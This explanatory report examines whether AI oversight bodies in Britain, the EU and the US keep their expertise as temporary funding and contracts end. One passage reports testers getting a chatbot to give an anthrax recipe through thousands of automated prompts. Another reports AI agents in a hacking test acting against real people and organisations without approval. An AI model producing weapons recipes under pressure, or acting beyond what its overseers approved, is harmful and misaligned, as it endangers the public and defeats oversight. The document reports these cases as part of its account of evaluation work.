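# Whether government expertise for overseeing AI survives when temporary funding ends

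## What technical capacity for AI oversight is and how governments pay for it

Technical capacity for AI oversight is what a government needs to test and judge advanced AI systems itself. It consists of skilled people, tools, access to the systems, and the authority to demand that access or act on the results. A government without it has to rely on what developers report about their own products, as most governments did until 2023. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The United States, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar groups, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The term "AI institute" covers any government body that evaluates advanced AI systems, whatever its official name.

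These bodies often run on time-limited funding, money given for a fixed period with no commitment to continue it, or hire specialists on contracts that end on a set date. It is hard to tell whether the expertise lasts beyond that date, because an office can keep its name and budget after the people who could do the work have left.

### What an oversight team does

The most technical part of the job is model evaluation, which means running structured tests of what an AI system can do or how well its safeguards hold. The Star describes four British testers who tried in spring 2026 to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and the chatbot eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. Work like this needs a programmer to write the algorithm and someone who knows enough biology to tell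 whether a recipe would work. Tests of hacking ability need security engineers who can build a realistic network for the AI system to attack. One such British test has 32 steps and would take a skilled person about 20 hours.

Evaluation also uses a lot of computing power. Evaluators usually cap how much computing an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps on its own) may use during a test, and the AI Security Institute found that raising the cap changes how capable the agent looks. A team with limited computing power may therefore wrongly report that a model cannot do something. The test environment must also be secure. During a routine hacking test in 2026, the institute discovered that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without testers' approval. It has since tightened the security of its evaluations.

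Oversight also requires access to models. Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, but testing one before release requires the developer to share it. Even then, testers may not learn everything about the model. The Star reported that the British researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained, although the AI Security Institute describes its access to companies' "development approaches" as privileged. Some tests also require secret information held by governments. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding paper for the institute, argues that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge.

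Advising ministers takes little computing power, but it requires people who can interpret test results and whom ministers trust. Jade Leung was chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute and the Prime Minister's AI adviser at the same time. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced an additional post for her as security adviser to the government's AI taskforce. Good advice also depends on recent tests. The institute reports that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, so an adviser whose team stopped testing a year ago would be describing models that few people still use.

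A team that writes standards turns testing practice into rules for what to measure, how to measure it, and what to disclose. It needs people with hands-on testing experience, enough computing to check that a method works, and companies willing to discuss their practices. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, attributes the institutes' influence on standards to in-house expertise combined with a government's legitimacy and its power to bring parties together.

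Investigating companies requires lawyers as well as engineers, and access that companies cannot refuse. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the EU's AI supervisor can evaluate general-purpose models, request information, ask for corrective action and apply sanctions. Britain's institute has no comparable powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that no law obliges companies to share models with it. Two teams with equally good engineers can therefore differ greatly in what they can find out.

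### Where the money and the staff come from

Governments combine several kinds of money with several kinds of job, and each combination has its own weak point.

| Arrangement | What it is | Who can end it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Money that a legislature grants for one budget year | The legislature, by not renewing it; never more than a year away |
| Multi-year settlement | A spending plan covering several years | The government, by revising the plan at a later budget |
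| Time-limited grant | Money for a fixed period, with no commitment to continue | Ends by itself on the set date; the funder may be able to cancel sooner |
| Supervisory fee | A charge on regulated companies that pays for the body supervising them | The legislature, by changing the law; usually slow |
| Private donation | Money, equipment or services from a company, foundation or individual | The donor, when the pledge runs out, or earlier if nothing binds the donor |
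| Permanent post | A government job with no end date | The employee, on notice; the government, through dismissal or redundancy procedures |
| Term appointment | A government job with a fixed end date | Ends by itself; either side may be able to end it sooner |
| Secondment | A worker on loan from another employer | Either employer or the worker; the loan often lasts only months |
| Contractor | An outside firm or person selling services to the government | The government, by not renewing, or either side under the contract's notice terms |

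In the United States, an authorisation law sets up a programme and lets it continue, and an appropriation law funds it. *Federal Budget* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that all 17 of the large departments and agencies it examined have permanent authorisations. Their legal existence is therefore secure, but they still need new funding regularly.

Appropriations last one fiscal year unless Congress specifies otherwise, according to *Appropriations Duration of Availability* (Aherne 2024). Long construction projects often get money for several years, but salaries typically get it for one, so an AI institute, whose main asset is its salaried staff, typically needs new funding every year. If the year ends and Congress has passed neither a new appropriation nor a temporary extension, the agency normally has to shut down the affected activities. Congress can also grant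 money that stays available for several years or until the agency has spent it, but the rules of both chambers require that an existing law first allow this.

A grant is in some ways safer than an annual appropriation. Once a US agency has committed money to an award, the recipient can keep spending it for the whole award period, even after the underlying appropriation has expired, within a limit of roughly five years, according to guidance from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service. A three-year grant may therefore protect a team better than annual appropriations for those three years, but it offers no protection afterward. The funding cliff is the date when such money ends with no replacement in place. Annual funding can stop in any year, but a legislature that has renewed it ten times will probably renew it again.

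A multi-year settlement helps an agency plan but doesn't guarantee the money, and governments revise such plans both up and down. In October 2026 the British government announced an extra £120 million for its institute, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. Even when companies fund an agency through supervisory fees, the US legislature still influences how long the agency may keep and use the income; Aherne notes that appropriations bills commonly set this period. Some support also comes as donations from AI companies. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models the government tests, will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory. It would be awkward for a testing body to depend on these companies'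 goodwill for equipment as well as for access to their models.

Temporary funding tends to lead to temporary jobs. US rules let agencies hire someone for a fixed term instead of permanently because of "uncertainty of future funding", according to eCFR's *Temporary and Term Employment*. These appointments normally last up to four years, but the Office of Personnel Management's *Temporary and Term Employment* (2022) raised the limit to ten for scientific, mathematical and information technology jobs, among others, with no automatic route to a permanent job. The office predicted that the longer term would make people less likely to leave early out of doubt about an extension, according to Government Executive's *The Biden Administration Will Allow Agencies to Appoint Some Employees* (2022). According to ExecutiveGov's *OPM to Instate Rule Allowing 10-Year Temp Hiring of Federal STEM Workers*,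 agencies had extended more than 37 percent of technical term appointments when the four years ran out, which suggests that much of the supposedly temporary work was not temporary.

British departments also use fixed terms to hire quickly. The civil service normally has to recruit through open competition, but leading AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, therefore let the AI institute skip the competition for certain specialists, for a fixed period. All fifteen of the institute's hires listed in the Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), including its head of testing, had 24-month approvals. Someone has to make the case for a temporary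 hire to become permanent, and *Exceptions* includes a category for such conversions.

Secondments can be even shorter. Those for lawyers at Britain's competition authority on the same 2025 list last five to eight months, after which the lawyers take what they have learned back to their firms. Contractors are common in technical fields because much of the work comes in projects, and the government may lose what a contractor knows about a testing system when the project ends.

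Permanent posts are more secure, but less so in a new office than the name implies. A US civil servant needs at least three years of service for full career tenure, under the rules in the eCFR. Probationary employees, meaning those recently hired or promoted, are easier to dismiss than others, and nearly everyone in a new AI institute is a recent hire.

### What it means for expertise to survive

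People who ask whether an AI institute "survived" may have any of five things in mind:

- The organisation: the office still exists, under its old name or a new one.
- Its people: those who did the technical work still do it for the government.
- Their working knowledge: somebody in government still knows how to run the tests, which results to distrust, and why the team built its tools the way it did.
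- Its function: the government still carries out the task, in that office or elsewhere.
- Its access and authority: companies still hand over models, and the office still has whatever powers it had to ask questions and act on the answers.

One of these layers can change or be lost while the others remain. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on strains in AI governance, reports that the British institute's mandate shifted twice in 15 months, from broad AI safety towards national security, while the organisation carried on. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It reversed the request in October, The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).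 Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, during which the institute still had its staff and tools but not the unreleased models it wanted to test.

The loss of working knowledge is the hardest to see from outside. Suppose a small country sets up a testing office with a three-year grant. The office hires fourteen engineers on three-year terms and six permanent administrators. Parliament likes the results and votes the office a full permanent budget in the last month of the grant. By then eleven engineers have taken other jobs, because nobody could promise them a fourth year, and the remaining three leave that spring. Their replacements find four hundred tests in the code library and cannot tell which ones still give valid results, so they publish summaries of the companies' own safety reports instead. The office has more secure funding than before and companies still send it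 models, but it has lost the expertise it built up under the grant.

Published scorecards could easily miss such a loss. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) checks whether a government has a permanent body or position for AI governance and whether it has made dedicated funding public. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) also covers legal authority and whether policy requires the oversight body to have technical, ethical and legal expertise. These criteria are sensible, but the hypothetical office could meet most of them in the year after its last engineer left. A count of offices could also show a loss when the expertise remains, for example if a ministry closes an office and moves the whole team to another one.

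### Three causes of loss

A government can lose its AI oversight expertise when a grant or an appropriation runs out and nothing replaces it, even if ministers still want the work.

An office with a full budget and a supportive minister can still lose its head of testing when their contract reaches an end date set two years earlier. In Britain, a department needs the Civil Service Commission's prior consent to keep a specialist in the higher pay bands beyond the approved period.

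Political support can end before funding and contracts do. A new government may dismiss probationary employees, change an institute's mandate, or stop pressing companies to cooperate. An appropriation protects an office only partly. According to the Congressional Research Service, US agencies must carry out spending laws as Congress enacted them, but they may have discretion over how to allocate the money. AI institutes are probably more exposed than most offices to a loss of political support because their influence depends on political backing and industry cooperation, as *Signals in the Noise* observes. Companies have less reason to volunteer access to an institute that its government has stopped defending.

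It is often difficult to tell whether politics, money or bad planning caused a loss of capacity. A government that has lost interest in a programme may let its grant lapse, and the budget documents will then show only that the money ended. If the mandate or the leadership changed well before the money stopped, politics is the more likely cause. If the same government kept renewing similar programmes, money or bad planning is more likely. When engineers resign because they expect their funding to end in six months, the cause is still funding, even though the budget was intact when they left.

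Some of the staff who leave when temporary funding ends would have left anyway. The Star reported that staff below the senior leadership of the British institute can earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty", a phrase that suggests they expect to leave eventually. A count of departures after the funding ends will therefore overstate the damage unless it is compared with the number who leave in an ordinary year.

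## What budgets and job notices say about AI bodies in Britain, the EU and elsewhere

Budgets and job notices are the most direct evidence of when an AI body's funding and staff contracts end. In both Britain and the EU, some staff face an end date before the funding does. At Britain's AI Security Institute, the time-limited appointments of a group of senior specialists end in 2027, while the published spending plan runs until March 2030. The EU's AI Office enforces a law with no end date, but the European Commission is recruiting new enforcement staff on one-year contracts.

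### How Britain funds its institute

The British institute began in 2023 with £100 million, which the government had first given to a taskforce modelled on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce. *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, reports that this was more than twice the EU AI Office's €46.5 million in funding. The institute later received £66 million a year, a rate at which £100 million would last about 18 months.

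In June 2025 the government gave the institute £240 million, its first long settlement, in the Spending Review, which set budgets for all departments over several years, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Four months earlier, ministers had replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". The science secretary, Kyle (2025), told MPs that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Ministers had therefore tied the institute more closely to national security before it got the money, but it is impossible to tell whether it would have got the same amount under its old name.

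In October 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the AI Security Institute's parent department, published the institute's yearly funding: £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). DSIT said in a footnote that this would "maintain current operations". It also warned that all the figures were a guide, because it might move money between years or away from programmes with disappointing results. The institute describes its funding more confidently, as £66 million per financial year with "long-term resourcing commitments".

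Inflation makes the cut larger in real terms. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, which is 16% below the £66 million the institute had that year. To keep pace with prices, the institute would have needed about £277 million over the four years, £37 million more than DSIT planned to give it.

Seven of the nine organisations and programmes listed in DSIT's plan get more cash in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, more than doubles, and DSIT promised to look for chances to increase it further. Besides the institute's budget, only Britain's contribution to EU programmes falls, partly because a temporary guarantee scheme is winding down. In 2025, then, the government meant to keep its AI testers at roughly their existing size while it expanded other research.

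A year later, in October 2026, the government reversed course and announced an extra £120 million, about three times the shortfall from inflation. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify which years the money covers. If the institute spent it evenly over the three financial years to March 2030, its budget would rise to £100 million a year. That would pay for a much bigger team but would not change the date the funding ends, so the institute would have more staff to lose if a future government let the funding lapse.

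The same Budget funded two new competitors for the institute's staff. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls, and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Both will need people with skills similar to those of the institute's security engineers, although anyone who moved would still work for the government. HM Treasury also described the support from OpenAI and Anthropic for the planned biosecurity laboratory as model credits, which the laboratory can use to run the companies' models but not to pay biologists.

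### Who works at the institute, and for how long

In August 2025 the AI Security Institute had about 250 staff, of whom about 90 were technical, according to Transformer. Its June 2026 advertisement for a new director, *Director AISI*, gave a total of about 200, with over 100 in technical roles. If both counts used the same method, the institute's workforce shrank by about a fifth in ten months while its technical team grew. The counts may instead have treated contractors or seconded staff differently. Neither shows how many people left. A technical team can grow from 90 to 100 by hiring ten people and losing none, or by hiring fifty and losing forty, which would leave it with far less experience.

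The institute's leadership has changed. Its website named Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director. By the end of November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) were signing as the institute's directors in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The June notice included a request that the new director stay for at least three years, but this was "an expectation only" and not binding on either side.

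Most of what is known about contracts at the AI Safety Institute, since renamed, concerns specialists it hired outside the normal open competition. In 2024 it advertised a technical job lasting 12 to 24 months, open to temporary employees, staff on loan from other departments, and secondees.

The Civil Service Commission lists fifteen highly paid appointments that DSIT reported between April and October 2025, each approved for 24 months. If each approval began at about the time of the report, all fifteen will expire between April and October 2027, seven of them in September and October. The posts include the head of testing, the head of alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended), the chief information security officer and the software engineering lead. The institute could therefore lose several of its most senior specialists more than two years before its funding plan ends.

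The institute may well keep them. The Commission can agree to extensions, and some of the fifteen may already have moved to permanent posts or left, since the list records appointments but not departures. But the institute has to act to keep people on these temporary contracts, which it normally wouldn't have to do for permanent employees.

The fast hiring route also depends on continued permission from the Civil Service Commission. Under a "class approval", a department can fill several posts of an agreed type without asking the Commission about each person. The Commission first allowed the institute only a small number of these hires and set conditions, including technical and behavioural interviews. It raised the number after the institute improved its processes and reporting, and has since extended the method to other organisations.

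Pay at the AI Security Institute also depends on a special arrangement. Its job notice *Cyber Security Researcher* divides each salary into ordinary civil service pay and a "technical talent allowance".

| Level | Base salary | Technical talent allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |

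The allowance makes up 45% to 55% of total pay. If the government stopped paying it, perhaps to bring the institute into line with the rest of the civil service, engineers would lose about half their pay without any change in the institute's headline budget. The advertised pay range for the director is £100,000 to £162,500, so a new director could earn less than some engineers.

Technical salaries are nevertheless a fairly small part of the institute's costs. If 100 technical staff all earned £135,000, their pay would come to £13.5 million before pensions and employer taxes, about a fifth of £66 million. Managers facing a 16% real cut could probably protect these salaries by spending less on other things, such as research grants. The institute's Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams. Cutting spending on computing would be riskier, but the institute has priority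 access to national supercomputers, so its own budget may not have to cover all the computing it needs.

This is why the contract dates and the allowance seem a more immediate threat to the institute's expertise than the flat budget was. Managers facing a moderate cut still have some choice about what to give up.

### What holds the British institute in place

No law establishes the institute as a separate body. It began as a directorate, or division, of DSIT, and ministers can reorganise or close a directorate without asking Parliament to change the law. DSIT had hired the institute's specialists and set its budget. In July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham merged DSIT with the Department for Business and Trade, as Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported. Yet three months later the institute received the extra £120 million.

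MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee oversee the merged department. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), they praised the institute's work but pointed out that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. They attributed the institute's success so far to voluntary cooperation from companies and its access to talent, and wrote that the government must protect both. They also listed the lack of statutory powers to obtain models among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

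Ministers had earlier avoided promising such powers. Asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get them, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a page that reproduces parliamentary answers. Parallel Parliament also carries an October 2025 answer in which Baroness Lloyd, asked about binding regulatory functions, described the institute's research and again pointed to existing regulators.

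Political support has so far sustained the institute, as a statute would elsewhere. The institute was founded under Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, and has continued under two Labour prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. On 30 November 2026 Burnham read parts of its directors' letter to a committee of MPs, including a warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He credited Sunak with founding the institute and called it "a global asset", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham also proposed that independent experts should check developers' work, possibly from inside the laboratories, which would increase demand for people who can do such checks.

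The institute has survived a change of governing party, which is encouraging, but all three prime ministers it has operated under wanted a testing body.

These documents cannot establish whether the institute's tests are any good. A budget shows how much money the government provides, and a job notice describes the people it hopes to hire. A prime minister who quotes the institute's advice trusts it but probably cannot check the experiments behind it. Better evidence comes from outside users. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who judge the institute "highly effective", point out that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, its free software for running tests. These users have technical staff and could choose other software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. However, their source is DSIT's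 own annual report, and even a reliable count would leave out vulnerabilities that the testers missed.

### AI skills in Britain's other regulators

Existing regulators also need technical staff if they are to supervise most uses of AI. A medical regulator may have to judge an AI system that reads scans, and a financial regulator one that approves loans. In her July 2025 answer, Clark promised that departments would support regulators "on their AI capability needs", but she gave no sum, number of posts or end date. While ministers have assigned most of the supervision to these regulators, their public commitment to the regulators' expertise is far vaguer than their commitment to the institute's.

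In November 2026 the MPs' committee was still asking for a strategy to explain how existing and new laws should work together. It also warned that the government cannot manage AI safety unless it can assemble the right skills.

Some of the missing expertise may come from private firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe an £11 million government fund for innovation in AI assurance, which means checking AI systems on behalf of others. They want the institute to help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, so that an accreditation body could certify those firms. A regulator could hire a certified firm instead of building its own team, but it would still need a few people who could judge whether a test was done carefully. The institute would need a wider mandate for this role, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff.

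### The EU's permanent law and temporary staff

Unlike the British institute, the European AI Office has a basis in law. Its duties come from the AI Act, which stays in force until the EU changes it. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to enforce the Act against companies that make general-purpose AI models. The two units that do this work, one for regulation and compliance and the other for safety, had a combined 71 staff at that time, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

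The European Commission wants to add about 40 people in 2027, which would enlarge the two units by more than half. Its call for applications, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (July 2026), is for technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals. The technology specialists will build and run model evaluations and help investigate companies. Recruits will be contract agents, EU employees on fixed terms, in a category officially called "contract staff for auxiliary tasks". A first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it up to a total of six years.

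Even these temporary posts are not certain. The Commission reserves the right to "adjust, postpone or cease recruitment" depending on the EU's budget for 2027 and its financial framework for 2028 to 2034, the seven-year plan that limits what the EU can spend. Someone who joins in mid-2027 will come up for renewal in mid-2028, during the first year of a framework that the EU had not yet agreed when it advertised the job.

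The work will grow at that point. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in sensitive areas of public life, to December 2027, and its rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2028. National authorities will handle many of these cases, but the AI Office will supervise AI systems from companies that also make the underlying model, and those inside very large online platforms and search engines.

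The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a notice for an administrative assistant in the AI Office, offers a first contract of twelve months, nine of them on probation. Renewal depends on "the interest of the service". The assistant may also help recruit other temporary staff for the office's enforcement work.

According to the same notice, some contract agents can get indefinite contracts, for example in EU agencies. The AI Office is a directorate inside a Commission department rather than an agency, and the jobs there in both notices are only fixed-term. The EU could therefore make these jobs more secure without creating a new kind of contract, although it might have to move the work to another body.

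The Commission may routinely renew its one-year contracts, and a contract agent who reaches the six-year limit will have stayed three times as long as a British specialist whose 24-month approval is not extended. But the limit could also cause many staff to leave at once. If the Commission hires 40 people in 2027, those who stay as long as they can will all reach the limit in 2033. They could make up more than a third of the two units' planned 111 staff, and would include people who had worked on enforcement almost from the start. The Commission would have to find them another type of post or replace them all in about a year. The notices cover only new jobs, so they don't show how many of the existing 71 staff are permanent officials who could retain the knowledge.

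### Why the AI Office struggles to recruit

Transformer found in autumn 2025 that the AI Office was short of technical staff even before any contracts had expired. The office had more than 125 staff in total and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, but it had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. Politis reported in August 2026 that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had been appointed chief scientific adviser, apparently the same post. If so, the post may have been vacant for well over a year after applications closed.

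Pay is part of the problem. Advertised salaries at the AI Office ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer. The British institute's technical salaries range from £85,000 to £135,000, or about $115,000 to $182,000 at the exchange rate in the same article, so its lowest technical salary is close to the AI Office's highest. EU staff pay little tax and may receive expatriation and family allowances, which narrows the gap. Both bodies pay far less than the leading AI companies.

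The Commission's hiring rules reduce the field further. Candidates must be EU citizens, know two EU languages, register in a central database and pass a standard test before the Commission can hire them. The Commission also faces informal pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small in any case. The British institute, by contrast, can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles.

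Hiring in Brussels takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. At least two AI Office staff moved to the British institute in 2025. One of the AI Office's early safety specialists had come from the British institute, but staff whose contracts are up for renewal each year have good reason to consider other jobs.

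These difficulties make the short contracts a bigger problem. An employer with many qualified applicants can replace someone who leaves at the end of a year, but the AI Office may need many months. By then, nobody may be left to explain the unfinished work. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in late 2024 that the two enforcement units needed at least 200 staff. Even if the Commission fills all 40 new posts and nobody leaves, the units will have little more than half that number.

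### Which end dates come first

The British dates for individual specialists below assume that each approval began when DSIT reported the appointment.

| Date | What happens | Body affected |
|---|---|---|
| April–October 2027 | 24-month approvals for fifteen senior specialists expire | AI Security Institute |
| End of 2027 | The EU's current seven-year financial framework ends | AI Office |
| During 2028 | First contracts of the 2027 recruits come up for renewal | AI Office |
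| March 2030 | The published funding plan ends | AI Security Institute |
| During 2033 | The 2027 recruits reach the six-year limit | AI Office |
| End of 2034 | The next financial framework ends | AI Office |

Both bodies' ability to keep specialists will be tested in 2027 and 2028, while political interest in AI is still high. If the British institute loses most of the fifteen specialists in 2027, the cause will probably be the contracts themselves or better offers from companies, rather than a lack of money, because its budget will have just gone up. In Brussels, it will be harder to tell whether money or contracts caused any departures, because the first renewals coincide with the start of a new financial framework.

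A useful early sign would be whether each employer offers extensions some months before these dates, because specialists who can easily find other work are unlikely to wait until the last week of their contracts.

### Institutes in other countries

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like Britain's and write that Britain often helped set them up. The count doesn't show which of these bodies have lasting budgets, permanent staff or a basis in law.

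Many of these institutes also depend partly on the British one. Those that use Inspect, its testing software, don't have to build their own, which matters most to a small team. Because Inspect is open source, they could keep using it if Britain stopped paying for it. But somebody would have to keep adapting it to new kinds of AI system, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect that it would need sustained government support to become an industry standard. A small institute could therefore become less able to test models after a funding decision in London, even if its own budget had not changed.

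## The United States AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

The US government has had an AI testing centre since 2023, with a budget of about $10 million a year. The centre learned to test advanced models, and then its parent agency went through a wave of dismissals. The centre went on to publish detailed evaluations under a new name, but later stopped publishing. It also lost two directors in 2026. Its funding was not cut during this period, so a funding cut cannot explain these changes.

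The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

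### From safety institute to standards centre

The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. By the end of 2024, the American and British institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But no law had established the American institute or required any company to cooperate with it.

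The institute's first director left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The same month, news reports described a plan to dismiss about 500 probationary employees across NIST, which many readers took to mean the end of the institute. In early March, NIST dismissed only about 70 people from the whole agency.

Neither number is a count of the institute's own losses. Its share of the 70 was probably small, since the dismissals covered all of NIST, but losing even a few people could have hurt it. A software industry association said in a statement on Senator Young's website that the British institute had ten times as many staff as the American centre. The British institute had 200 to 250 people in 2025 and 2026, so by that ratio the American one would have had 20 to 25. Losing five specialists would have cut its staff by a fifth or more. The figure of 500 is therefore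 a poor guide to the damage, and so is the fact that most of the dismissals never happened. Some of the people who expected to be dismissed may have found other jobs before NIST decided.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Standards and Innovation". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement from the group that the institute's core mission would continue under the new name. He thought lawmakers would find it harder to give the centre enough resources and authority. The White House put more emphasis on the break from the old institute. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, celebrated the safety institute's replacement at a congressional hearing in January 2026.

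The centre's output in the following year supports Carson's reading. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, that reported shortcomings and security risks. On 1 May 2026 it published an evaluation of the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, praised this work in a June letter and wrote that the centre's experts had become a trusted resource for leading American developers (Senator Budd's office, 2026). So the centre could still test advanced models more than a year after the dismissals, with about as much money as before.

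### Two directors and an order to stop publishing

In April 2026 the centre got a new director, who was fired within days. Chris Fall took over and resigned after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported on 21 July that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, would run the centre as acting director. The Senate had confirmed Raman, a mechanical engineer from Purdue University, as head of NIST two months earlier. He still held both jobs in November.

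A leadership vacancy probably matters more at the centre than in an ordinary government office. The centre gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements, which someone with standing has to negotiate. Specialists deciding between the centre and a much better-paid job at an AI company will also want to know who will lead it next year. Raman may do the work well, but he also has to run the rest of NIST.

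Neither departure followed a budget cut. The administration was asking Congress to more than double the centre's funding in the month it fired the first director.

In June, the centre was reported to have been ordered to stop publishing its findings about advanced models. Budd's letter, dated 26 June, cites a Wall Street Journal article from 9 June. A week before that article, Trump had signed an executive order on AI security. It instructed three other bodies to develop a classified process for measuring how good advanced models are at hacking: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The order also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. According to MeriTalk, CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025.

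There is a reasonable case for secrecy, since a detailed public account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals. Budd agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical, but he asked the White House to let the centre keep working alongside the intelligence agencies and to allow publication "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help outside researchers improve their tests, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. By August other members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

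The order also clashed with the administration's own budget request. In April it had asked for about $5 million for the centre's "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models", according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a July hearing. Two months later, the White House reportedly stopped the publishing. This looks more like different officials wanting different things from the same small team than a plan to run the centre down.

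### Closer to the White House

In September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. NIST adopted the new term throughout, and by the end of the month it was in the title of the agency's general web page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017). The centre's second renaming therefore seems to reflect a government-wide change of language, whereas the first came with a change of emphasis.

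The more important change that autumn was not publicly announced. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, and the White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre. The account is plausible but thinly sourced, and it does not show whether anyone has changed a finding as a result.

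Critics quoted in the ABC News report fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The second view is plausible because the British institute, whose chief technology officer also advised the prime minister, received a large funding increase in October 2026.

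In Washington, though, the president can only ask for money. Congress has to grant it, and several of the members most interested in the centre want to see its results. If closeness to the White House means that the centre publishes nothing, its supporters in Congress will have less evidence to argue for a bigger budget. The timing doesn't support the prominence argument either, because the administration asked for the increase in April, months before the reported change in autumn, so the request can't have been a reward for the new arrangement. A better test will be whether the White House fights for the centre in the final negotiations over the 2027 budget.

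### What the centre gets and what it has been promised

Figures given for the centre's budget range from $10 million to $100 million a year, but Congress has granted only the lowest amount.

| Source of the figure | Amount for the centre | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Money granted |
| NIST's own figure for its 2026 base | $11 million | The starting point for the 2027 request |
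| Administration's request for 2027 | $27 million or $28 million | A proposal to Congress |
| House committee bill | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | Permission to appropriate, if the bill becomes law |
| Obernolte amendment to that bill | $100 million a year | Withdrawn |

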